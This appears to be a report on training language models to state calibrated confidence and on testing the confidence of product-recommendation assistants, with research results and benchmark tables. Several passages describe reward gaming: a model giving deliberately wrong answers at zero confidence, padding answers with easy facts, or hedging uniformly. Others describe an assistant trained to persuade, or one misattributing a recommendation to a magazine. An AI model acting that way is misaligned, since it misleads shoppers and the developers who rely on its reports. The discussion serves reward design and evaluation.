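A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probabilities under which nobody can expect a better score by stating anything other than their true estimate. The Brier score is one example. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used it in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Their method, called RLCR, uses this reward:

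reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average squared gap is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Subtracting this from the average correctness, p, gives an average reward of

p² − (q − p)²

The second part is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.60 and about 0.24 if it states 0.95. The first part grows with p, so the model also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

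The reward needs its correctness term. Without it, a model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and receive the maximum score of 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would average −0.24. Even with the correctness term, replacing the squared gap with the logarithmic score, which is also proper but has no upper limit on its penalties, would favor the deliberately wrong answer. The honest 60% answer would average about −0.07, and the wrong one would still receive 0.

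A reward function can give its highest reward for honest confidence and still penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses one such function, Overconfidence-k, where k is an adjustable setting. With k at 10 and an answer that is right 60% of the time, overstating confidence by 0.3 lowers the average reward by 0.03, while understating it by 0.3 lowers the reward by 0.06. A model that can't estimate its chances exactly would therefore get a higher reward by leaning towards overconfidence. The RLCR reward falls by 0.09 for either error. The developer of a shopping assistant might want the opposite bias, since false confidence probably harms shoppers more than unnecessary doubt.

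Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had incomplete evidence. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Average accuracy on other sets | Average ECE on other sets |
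|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues just told the model trained for correctness to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

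The gain was smaller on unfamiliar questions, where confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 points on average (an ECE of 0.21). The model also sometimes gave several incompatible answers confidences that added up to more than 100%, like being 70% sure that A is better than B and 60% sure that B is better than A. A model that learned calibration from trivia could make similar errors when recommending vacuums.

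### Fine-tuning without confidence labels

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on examples that pair each answer with the confidence the model should have stated. Nobody knows the right figure for a single answer, so Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) used GPT-3's average accuracy on similar questions instead.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) needs no labels beyond whether each answer was right. After the model answers, the method takes the probability the model assigns to every confidence figure from 0 to 100. It then calculates the squared gap between each figure and the actual result, and averages these gaps, weighted by the model's probabilities.

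For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.7 to stating "90%" confidence and 0.3 to stating "50%". If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. If it is right, the loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.08. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. Over many answers, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to its real chance of being right.

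Li and colleagues trained three small models on HotpotQA and tested them on five sets of questions. Average expected calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen. On school mathematics problems, Qwen's calibration error hardly changed. Developers can't assume that a method that works on one model will work as well on another.

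### Training needs examples of doubt

A model can't learn to state low confidence from examples that nearly all show high confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, ran into this problem when trying to teach a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state in one answer what ten repeated answers would reveal. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Each question's confidence label depended on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. (These labels required an answer key, although "self-consistency" usually means agreement among answers, right or wrong.)

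Cacioli's plan for the experiment, published in advance, was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence labels, and the model learned to say 95% almost every time. The probability that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.554 to 0.509, where 0.5 is no better than random. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points.

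In an unplanned second attempt, Cacioli kept all 2,000 questions. The chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one rose to 0.774, but the model almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, so it could separate good answers from bad ones but exaggerated the difference. Accuracy fell again, by 7.5 points. The experiment used one small model and one training run per version, but the cause of the first failure is clear enough to apply elsewhere. If developers trained an assistant only on vacuums with an obvious winner, it would probably learn that one always exists.

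Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because it can only reward the confidence figures a model tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before this training began, three models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. A model that states 50% in one answer out of 50 has only a 28% chance of stating it at least once in 16 attempts. The reviews of A and B support a figure near 50%, so a model may rarely discover that such a figure is rewarded.

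Wang and colleagues also show that the training signal for each confidence figure is proportional to how often the model uses it, so rarely used figures get little signal. ConfTuner probably has the same problem, because its loss includes every figure but weights each one by the model's probability of using it.

Training a model with RLCR reduced its calibration error, but its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones didn't improve during training. In the final mathematics tests, the RLCR model did separate them better, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.72 for the original model. Its confidence still responded weakly to difficulty. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy dropped by 39% but average confidence dropped by only about 10%.

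Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the share of the 50 answers that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong answer 0.3, so the targets average 0.6, the same as the success rate. Wang and colleagues then use equal numbers of examples for each target so that training covers the whole range. Wrong answers are used to train only the model's stated confidence, not its reasoning.

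Adding this step to RLCR lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, without reducing average accuracy. It seems the most useful recent improvement for product recommendations, because thin evidence calls for confidence levels that models seldom state.

### Rewarding what the reader concludes

RLCR and ConfTuner score confidence stated as a number, but shoppers mostly read prose. Two projects from 2024 trained models on the effect of their wording. Newer models have overtaken the ones these projects used, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the methods are still relevant.

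Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a model against a simulated listener. The model wrote ten answers to each trivia question, and a second model decided whether to accept each one. The researchers blanked out the answer itself, so the listener had to judge how confident the rest of the text sounded. They ranked the results in this order:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
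2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

They then trained the model to prefer the better text in each pair. Five people judged answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. The five accepted 32 wrong answers out of 79 total answers from the original Mistral 7B, and 17 out of 78 from the trained version. The number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30.

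The model also began to abstain, though no training example showed it doing so. In automated tests, its abstention rate rose from 0.8% to 25%. On questions that invite common misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. The model could also be rude when it was confident, and justified one correct answer with "Pearl Harbor. Duh."

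In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whole paragraphs, which are more like shopping answers because they contain many claims. They first had Llama 2 7B write several paragraphs on the same topic. Another model combined these into one and gave each claim a confidence based on how many of the original paragraphs contained it. They then trained Llama to imitate the result.

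In the next stage, a simulated reader used Llama's paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer. The logarithmic score is safe here because the reward depends on the true answer, so writing a deliberately wrong paragraph would not increase it.

Human readers' predictions were better calibrated, and about as accurate, when based on these paragraphs rather than on those of a model trained only for factual accuracy. The model also stated its confidence when writing biographies, which weren't in the training data. In one, it wrote that it was 75% confident that an engineer had been a chief designer for certain Formula 1 teams and 50% confident about his work for others. But the biographies became more accurate partly because their claims were vaguer. A shopping assistant could likewise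 improve its accuracy by replacing "B runs for 40 minutes" with "B has a decent battery".

### Matching hedges to repeated answers

All these methods need an answer key, and there isn't one for an untested vacuum. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works without an answer key, called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The model answers each question ten times, and the confidence in an answer is the share of the other answers that don't contradict it. A table converts this share into a phrase, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% or "very likely" for 80% to 90%. Another model adds the phrase to the answer, and the original model is trained on the result.

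The researchers scored how well the model's hedges matched the consistency of its answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. Training raised OLMo2 13B's score from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the model to express uncertainty raised it to only 0.58. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

Some of the resulting sentences are strange. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the model answered in one attempt that it was "almost impossible that Roger Michell directed" it. The phrase was meant to convey low confidence in Michell, but any reader would take it as a denial. On one set of obscure questions, the model called its own answer impossible or almost impossible more than half the time. If an assistant picked A in seven runs out of ten and B in three, this method would have it call B "unlikely" or worse whenever it picked B. It would be better for the assistant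 to say that it has no clear favourite.

Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is consistently wrong will remain confidently wrong after this training. For example, Chu and Hou's models always chose the known brand when only the names differed, so the training would teach them to call that choice "certain".

### A proposal for products

The training studies above mostly used trivia, reading comprehension and mathematics. The proposal below for adapting their methods to product recommendations is untested.

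To score a model's claims that one product is better than another, trainers need outcomes to compare them with. The best source is an independent test that compares both products, hidden from the model until it answers. The test should be newer than the model's training data. Otherwise, the model may remember which product won and learn to base its confidence on that memory instead of the evidence it was given.

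Trainers could then show the model the same pair of products with different amounts of evidence. Damani and colleagues varied the evidence by removing paragraphs. For example, the pair could be two vacuums that a laboratory has compared on carpet. The 57% success rate below comes from de Langhe and colleagues' study, and the other rates are assumptions.

| Evidence shown to the model | How often its pick wins the hidden test | Confidence that earns the highest reward |
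|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' pages | 50% | 0.50 |
| The same pages and customer ratings | 57% | 0.57 |
| The same pages, ratings and an earlier independent test | 90% | 0.90 |

Trainers should vary the evidence about a product by removing real evidence, and should never invent any. The product and the outcome then stay the same, so only the evidence can explain a change in confidence. If trainers wrote glowing reviews for randomly chosen vacuums, the reviews would have no connection to how well the vacuums clean, and the model would learn to ignore genuine reviews too.

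A simple right-or-wrong reward doesn't work well when several picks may be acceptable. If a laboratory scores three vacuums at 82, 81 and 60 and its measurements vary by about two points, picking the second is hardly a mistake. For claims that one product beats another, trainers could count a tie as 0.5. Scoring the model on the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome still rewards honesty, but the stated figure then means the chance of a win plus half the chance of a tie.

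Developers could count any product that scores within two points of the winner as a good choice, and train the model to estimate separately the chance that its pick is good and the chance that it is the best. The model might then say that product B has a 0.9 chance of being a good choice and a 0.4 chance of being the best one. If it gave only one figure, shoppers could mistake the chance that B is good for the chance that it is the best.

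Trainers also have to decide which claims to score. Under the RLCR reward, a claim stated with its true probability p of being correct receives p² on average, so "both are in stock" at 0.99 receives 0.98, while a ranking of two nearly tied products at 0.53 receives 0.28. If the reward were averaged over whatever claims the model chose to make, the model would learn to pad its answers with easy facts and leave out the ranking.

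Band and colleagues' method suggests a solution. A simulated shopper could read each recommendation and answer a fixed set of questions, including which vacuum cleans carpet better and how likely that is. Some questions could cover evidence quality, such as how many people reviewed vacuum A and whether a laboratory has tested it. Trainers would know the answers to the evidence questions from the material they gave the model, so this part of the training would work even for products that no laboratory has tested.

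### How the training could go wrong

The model could learn to hedge everything. If the three kinds of evidence in the table were equally common, a model that matched its confidence to each would earn 0.46 on average, while one that always gave 66% confidence would earn 0.43 and have an ECE of zero. The 0.03 difference is a small reward for learning to assess evidence. Trainers can detect constant hedging by comparing the model's confidence across the three versions of the same pair.

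A model could also learn to judge its sources by their tone. Laboratories tend to write flatly and manufacturers enthusiastically, so flat writing would predict reliable evidence during training. A manufacturer could exploit this by describing an invented test in a sober style, much like the fake clinical trial that swayed Chu and Hou's models. Trainers could reduce the risk by rewriting each piece of evidence in several tones without changing its content or the outcome.

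If the reward covers only the confidence figure, the model could also copy "superb on pet hair" from the manufacturer's page and add "55% confident". The figure would be calibrated, but the shopper might remember "superb" instead. A reward based on what a simulated shopper concludes would penalize this, provided the simulation responds to hedges roughly as people do.

Laboratories are also more likely to test well-known products, so a model could learn to be more confident about familiar brands. It might then be too confident about an untested vacuum from a famous brand. Developers could check for this by holding back whole brands and product categories from training, then testing the model on them.

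LACIE treats an accepted wrong answer as the worst result, but a shop could misuse the same tools by counting every sale as a success, which would train its assistant to persuade. A well-meaning developer could also undo the calibration later by training the model with a reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores. Developers therefore need to check calibration after all other training is finished.

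## Testing calibration on product recommendations

A developer who has trained an assistant to state calibrated confidence still has to check that confidence against outcomes. Unlike trivia questions, product comparisons have no answer key, so the tester has to decide what counts as the right answer to whether Vacuum B is better than Vacuum A. This decision can change an assistant's score more than replacing the model would.

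### Choosing an answer key

Laboratory scores are usually the best standard for checking claims about performance. Which?, a UK consumer organization that buys nearly every product it tests, used its own scores to check recommendations from the free version of ChatGPT in 20 product categories. Morgan reports in *AI told us to buy these 8 products* that fewer than half of the searches produced a good set of products. The cordless vacuums that ChatGPT suggested for under £200 averaged 58% in the tests. One scored 36%, partly because it needed several passes over the same patch of carpet to lift pet hair.

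CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* describes a similar check in Australia in October 2024. ChatGPT "highly recommended" a robot vacuum that had scored 25% on pet hair in CHOICE's tests. Both articles cover old models and feature the worst picks, so we can't use them to estimate a current error rate. Neither organization asked the chatbots how confident they were.

Laboratories can also disagree. CHOICE judged that one bassinet's mattress was a suffocation risk, but the manufacturer had another accredited laboratory retest the mattress, and it passed. Whether an assistant that called the bassinet safe was marked correct would depend on which laboratory's result was used as the answer key. Laboratory scores also don't measure how well a product suits a particular person, and many products have no score.

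Returns can reveal problems that buyers notice in the first few weeks of use, such as noise, weight and early faults. But a buyer may return a good vacuum because she found it cheaper elsewhere, or keep a bad one because repacking it is a nuisance. Returns also miss faults that appear later, and they can't show how an alternative vacuum would have performed.

A tester can check a claim about satisfaction against ratings that arrive after the recommendation. If A eventually collects 200 reviews, the tester can see whether its share of satisfied reviewers is higher than B's. But these ratings have the same biases as earlier ones, and they are a poor check on claims about cleaning, since star ratings agree with laboratory results for only 57% of product pairs.

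Experts can instead write a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria for judging answers to a particular request. One criterion might be whether the answer respects the budget. Rubrics are useful when evidence is thin because they can include credit for admitting that nobody has tested A. But an answer can meet every criterion and still recommend the vacuum that cleans worse.

The last option is to compare the assistant's pick with what people on a forum recommended to the same person. Those people answered a real request, but they may have owned only one of the products, and a good pick that nobody mentioned would count as wrong.

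The tester therefore needs a different source of correct answers for each kind of claim. The tester can check whether a product exists by looking in a catalog, as in Ravikumar's audit, but only the shopper can say whether a vacuum is too loud for her.

### Marking real advice

Even simple facts can be hard to grade. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) divides advice into six stages and lists 19 ways it can fail, along with the evidence needed to confirm each failure.

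| Stage | Possible failures | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the request | Omitting a relevant fact; inventing one; changing who holds a preference or whether it is positive | The text of the request |
| Beliefs the model adds | Making an unsupported inference; presenting an assumption as the user's own view; contradicting the request | The request, and the source of each belief |
| Requirements | Omitting one; changing its value; confusing a requirement with a preference; not admitting that no product meets them all; excluding a type the user allowed | The user's wording, and sometimes the range of products on the market |
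| Candidates | Considering too few; including a product that doesn't exist or isn't available; including one from the wrong price or quality tier | The list of candidates, and product data for the right place and date |
| Filtering | Discarding a suitable product; keeping an unsuitable one | The lists before and after filtering, and product facts |
| Choice | Ranking against the user's priorities; contradicting its own explanation; changing the pick between repeated runs | The priorities, the explanation, and repeated answers to the same request |

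Suppose a parent wants a car with at least six seats. If the model records the six-seat minimum but then searches for cars with at least five, it has changed the requirement. If it keeps the requirement but picks a five-seater, the mistake is in filtering. Both errors can lead to the same bad recommendation, but a developer would fix them differently.

Hallak and colleagues list possible failures but don't estimate how common each one is. Their prototype software for detecting them is also crude. Its check for invented facts agreed with a full reading of the answers in only 36% of the cases that the reading could settle, partly because it counted paraphrases as inventions. To detect unstable picks, the software only counts hedge words and doesn't score stated confidence.

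Hallak and colleagues also checked real answers against product facts. They took 149 requests for car advice that specified a drivetrain or transmission, such as four-wheel drive or a manual gearbox, and collected three answers to each from seven models. They compared the resulting 3,129 answers with US and Canadian government records and manufacturers' specifications. A smaller check covered headphones that had to be wired, wireless or Bluetooth.

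| | Cars | Headphones |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 3,129 | 924 |
| Confirmed to meet the requirement | 356 | 795 |
| Confirmed to conflict with it | 34 | 0 |
| Unresolved or otherwise classified | 2,739 | 129 |
| Accuracy if all of those were wrong | 11% | 86% |
| Accuracy if all of those were right | 99% | 100% |

Half of the 34 conflicts came from one small model, Mistral-14B, and none came from GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.8. The large remainder resulted mostly from caution. The same car can have different drivetrains in different years, versions and countries, and 75 of the 149 requests didn't show where the buyer lived. The remainder also includes answers that disclosed a trade-off, which are hard to call right or wrong.

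If we ignore the 2,739 answers that the testers couldn't judge, accuracy is 356 out of 390, or 91%. An assistant that stated 91% confidence every time would then look perfectly calibrated. But its accuracy on all the answers could be anywhere from about 11% to 99%, so it could be overconfident by 80 points or underconfident by 8. The 390 answers are also unlikely to be typical, because a car sold with only one type of transmission is much easier to check than one sold with several. Any accuracy figure for product advice should therefore include the share of answers the testers could judge. The claims tested were also easy ones, since testers can look up a drivetrain on a specification sheet but can't look up which product is better.

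### Agreement with the community and with itself

Grading against forum recommendations would leave fewer answers ungraded, but the scores depend heavily on what counts as a match. Hallak and colleagues compared the models' picks with products named in Reddit replies to the same requests. GPT-5.4's car picks matched the top community product 6.8% of the time and any listed product 24.8% of the time. All seven models scored between 5.2% and 6.8% under the stricter rule, so the choice of rule mattered far more than the choice of model.

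The community picks were also weak evidence of quality. In a larger set of car requests, 82% of the top products each came from a single comment. The lists also included products that commenters had criticized and fragments such as "Hyundai has".

A more useful experiment tested whether each model's recommendations matched its later judgments. Six models each made three recommendations for each of 150 car requests. When a recommendation differed from a community pick chosen in advance, the same model received both names, without their sources, in a fresh conversation and picked the better car for the request. It made the comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and could also rate the cars equal or decline to choose.

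The models preferred the community's alternative both times in 1.9% to 6.5% of these disagreements. The rate was about 4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.5% for GPT-5.4, compared with 10% and 11% in a similar test with laptops.

These reversals can be used to test a model's confidence without an answer key, though they don't show that the community was right. If a model recommends one car and then calls another better for the same person, at least one judgement is wrong, so a model that sounded certain both times was overconfident at least once. A low reversal rate is less informative. Llama-8B had the lowest rate, 1.9%, but in 26% of its disagreements it chose whichever car came first.

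### What shopping benchmarks score

Most shopping benchmarks test whether a model can find a product that meets a request. *ShoppingBench* (2025) has 3,310 instructions and over 2.5 million products. *MMShopBench* (2026) uses real shopping logs that include images, and *RealWorldShop* (2026) simulates full conversations with shoppers. *AgenticShop* (2026) covers product searches across the open web. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), models fill a basket within a budget using coupons, and the best setup fully succeeded on 61.2% of tasks. *EComAgentBench* (2026) requires the model to end by recommending exactly one product, so it can't reward a model for declining to rank two untested products.

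*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 145 difficult shopping problems with lists of suitable products, which 35 experts helped build. It scores them with F1, which combines the share of recommended products that are on the list with the share of listed products that the model found. GPT-5.2 scored 17.8% and human experts scored 30.0%. Only 39% of the experts' recommendations were on the lists, which suggests either that the problems were very hard or that the lists left out some suitable products.

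On a second measure, the products GPT-5.2 recommended met 52% of the requirements, while the experts' picks met 68%. But when Tou and colleagues marked the reasons given for each recommendation, GPT-5.2 scored 92% and the experts 91%. A shopper who judged the model by its explanations could easily think it was as good as an expert at choosing products.

Another language model did much of this marking, so a calibration score can depend on which model was the judge. GPT-5's products met 49% of the requirements when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them, but 37% when DeepSeek-V3.2 did. If GPT-5 had estimated that they met 49%, it would have been calibrated under Gemini and overconfident by 12 points under DeepSeek. Rankings may be less sensitive to the choice of judge, since the three models that Tou and colleagues compared in this way came in the same order under every judge.

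Two benchmarks from 2026 focus more on the advice itself. *Shopping Reasoning Bench* (Fan, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,863 expert criteria to grade conversations on 525 shopping tasks. Nine models met 57% to 77% of the criteria, and their scores fell by 4 to 18 points as conversations went on.

*CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to scoring uncertainty. One of its measures, "uncertainty preservation", checks whether an answer leaves open details the shopper hasn't given, such as her destination. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 96% of these checks and Claude Opus 5 passed 91%, while two smaller Qwen models passed about two thirds. The prompt told the models to leave such details open, so they might do worse without that instruction.

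The models were less careful about products than about the shopper's needs. Claims that the supplied product records didn't support made up 31% of failures on required criteria, and unjustified claims that a product suited the shopper made up another 22%. Only 6% came from treating the shopper's unknown needs as known. An assistant might therefore ask a shopper whether noise bothers her and still tell her, with no evidence, that product A is superb at picking up pet hair.

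Dai and colleagues also report how many of the applicable criteria the judges could settle, which would prevent the problem with the 2,739 car answers. But none of the benchmarks, including theirs, appears to require models to give the probability that a recommendation is right, so none measures calibration.

### Four tests of confidence

The most direct test is to have the assistant predict which of two products will win a laboratory test. For vacuum cleaners, a laboratory would run both over the same carpet with the same amount of cat hair and keep the result secret until the assistant had named a winner and stated a probability. The tester would repeat this with many pairs and calculate the Brier score. Which? and CHOICE have done part of this by comparing chatbots' picks with their own laboratory scores, but they didn't hide published results or ask for probabilities.

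Laboratory noise limits how accurately any assistant can predict test results. If noise makes the worse product win one test in ten, even an assistant that knew which product was better would be right only 90% of the time, so it should state 90% confidence in its predictions.

Another test is to remove evidence and check whether the assistant's confidence falls. For Vacuum B, the tester asks, "How likely is it that more than 80% of B's buyers are satisfied?" and shows the assistant all 200 reviews, a sample of 20 with the same 90% share of positive reviews, or none. The answers below are calculated from the earlier Beta(8,2) prior and assume that reviewers are typical buyers.

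| Reviews shown | Updated curve | Chance that more than 80% are satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 180 positive out of 200 | Beta(188,22) | over 0.99 |
| 18 positive out of 20 | Beta(26,4) | 0.86 |
| None | Beta(8,2) | 0.56 |

The figures depend on the prior, so a tester shouldn't mark the assistant down for giving 0.80 instead of 0.86. But if it gives 0.90 all three times, it isn't accounting for the amount of evidence. The tester should replace the deleted reviews with irrelevant text, such as comments about delivery, so that a shorter prompt can't explain a change in the assistant's confidence.

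The choice of test question also matters. Asking whether B satisfies a larger share of buyers than A would be a poor test, because under the same prior, removing all the reviews only lowers the correct probability from 0.53 to 0.50. Damani and colleagues removed evidence when training a model on trivia, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues varied sample sizes and found that models' phrases hardly changed. The shopping benchmarks above don't include a test that removes or varies evidence.

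A similar test changes only the source of a claim. One version attributes the claim that a vacuum "lifts 95% of cat hair in one pass" to the manufacturer, and the other attributes it to an independent laboratory. The assistant reads each version and states how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose the chance was 50% before the assistant read either version. If manufacturers make such claims equally often whether or not they are true, the manufacturer's version should leave the chance at 50%. If a laboratory is nine times as likely to report this result when it is true as when it is false, the laboratory's version should raise the chance to 90%.

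These ratios are assumptions, so the test can show whether confidence moves in the right direction but not whether it is calibrated. An invented vacuum works best because the model's training data contains nothing about it. Schuster and colleagues' experiment with contradictory tables is a close precedent that included fictional products, but it measured the models' internal probabilities rather than their stated confidence.

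The remaining test measures how shoppers understand the recommendation. The assistant writes its recommendation and privately records the probability that its pick will win the laboratory test. People who haven't seen the reviews then read the recommendation and estimate the same probability. Suppose the assistant records 60% for every pair and is right 60% of the time, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. If its wording leads readers to estimate 85%, their Brier score is 0.30, and the whole difference comes from the wording.

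Several readers should judge each answer, because people can interpret a word like "likely" differently. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is a good precedent, but it used trivia and exam questions, not product recommendations.

### How many pairs to test

If an assistant's true hit rate is p and it predicts n independent pairs, the standard error of the measured rate is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

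With a hit rate of 60% and 96 pairs, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/96) = 0.05. Two standard errors give a margin of ten percentage points, so the measured rate would usually fall between 50% and 70%. This is precise enough to detect overconfidence in an assistant that claims 85% confidence on average, but not in one that claims 65%. Halving the margin to five points would take 384 pairs.

Checking each level of confidence separately takes more pairs. For a margin of error of ten percentage points, the tester would need about 96 pairs where the assistant says 60%, 75 where it says 75% and 36 where it says 90%, or 207 in total. An assistant that almost never says 60% may not provide enough predictions at that level, however many pairs the tester uses.

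Pairs that share a product aren't independent. Fourteen vacuums form 91 pairs, but if the assistant is wrong about one vacuum, up to 13 of its predictions could be wrong for the same reason. Ninety-six pairs with no product in common require 192 products, for example about five pairs from each of 20 categories. Even then, many of the predictions could be affected by one mistaken belief, such as that more expensive products always clean better.

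Repeating a question doesn't add a new pair either. If each of k answers to the same question tends to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of r, the answers are worth

effective number = total answers/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Asking about each of 96 pairs five times gives 480 answers. With a correlation of 0.8 between answers about the same pair, these provide about as much information as 114 independent answers. Hallak and colleagues accounted for this by grouping answers by request when they estimated their margins of error.

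Repeated runs are still useful because they show how much an assistant's behaviour varies. Tou and colleagues ran each problem five times. GPT-5.2 passed an average of 35% of their safety questions, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between runs, so a single run could have made it look noticeably safer or less safe than it was.

### Memory, shortcuts and the app

Testers, like trainers, have to keep the assistant from relying on memory of which product won. The safest way is to use unpublished laboratory results, which the assistant can't have memorized or find on the web. For older results, the tester can check for memorization by turning off web search and asking which product won in each pair, giving only the product names. If the assistant picks well over half of the winners, it has either memorized the results or learned something useful about the brands.

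A model's memory seems to help little with obscure products. Without search tools, the models that Tou and colleagues tested found only 1% to 3% of the suitable products. Assistants can also credit reviewers with recommending products they haven't tested. LLMBase's *ChatGPT product recommendations test shows consistent accuracy problems* describes a check by the magazine *Wired*, in which ChatGPT presented a pair of headphones as *Wired*'s recommendation before the magazine's reviewers had tested them.

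A simple rule can score well even on a hidden test. In one experiment, Hallak and colleagues gave models one product from the community and four popular alternatives. Always choosing the least popular product, without reading the request, would have beaten every model. Pairs of vacuums could have the opposite flaw if the more famous or more expensive one usually wins. The tester should therefore report how well simple rules such as "pick the more expensive one" would have done on the same pairs.

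The app that shoppers use can behave differently from the same company's model accessed through the API, because the app may add its own instructions, search results, product feeds and memories of the user. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested the two separately in their audit partly for this reason. Tou and colleagues also collected answers from ChatGPT's deep research feature by hand. It scored 22.5% on finding suitable products, compared with 17.8% for GPT-5.2 through the API, but its reasons were valid less often (83% compared with 92%). The two systems differ in more than their interface, so the gap can't be attributed to the app alone.

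The API is better for tests that remove evidence or change its source, because the tester can control everything the model reads. Readers should judge the wording of answers from the app, since that is what shoppers see, and those answers should ideally come from new accounts with no stored memories. The hidden laboratory test is worth running on both, with the date and model version recorded, because a company can change the app or the API without notice.
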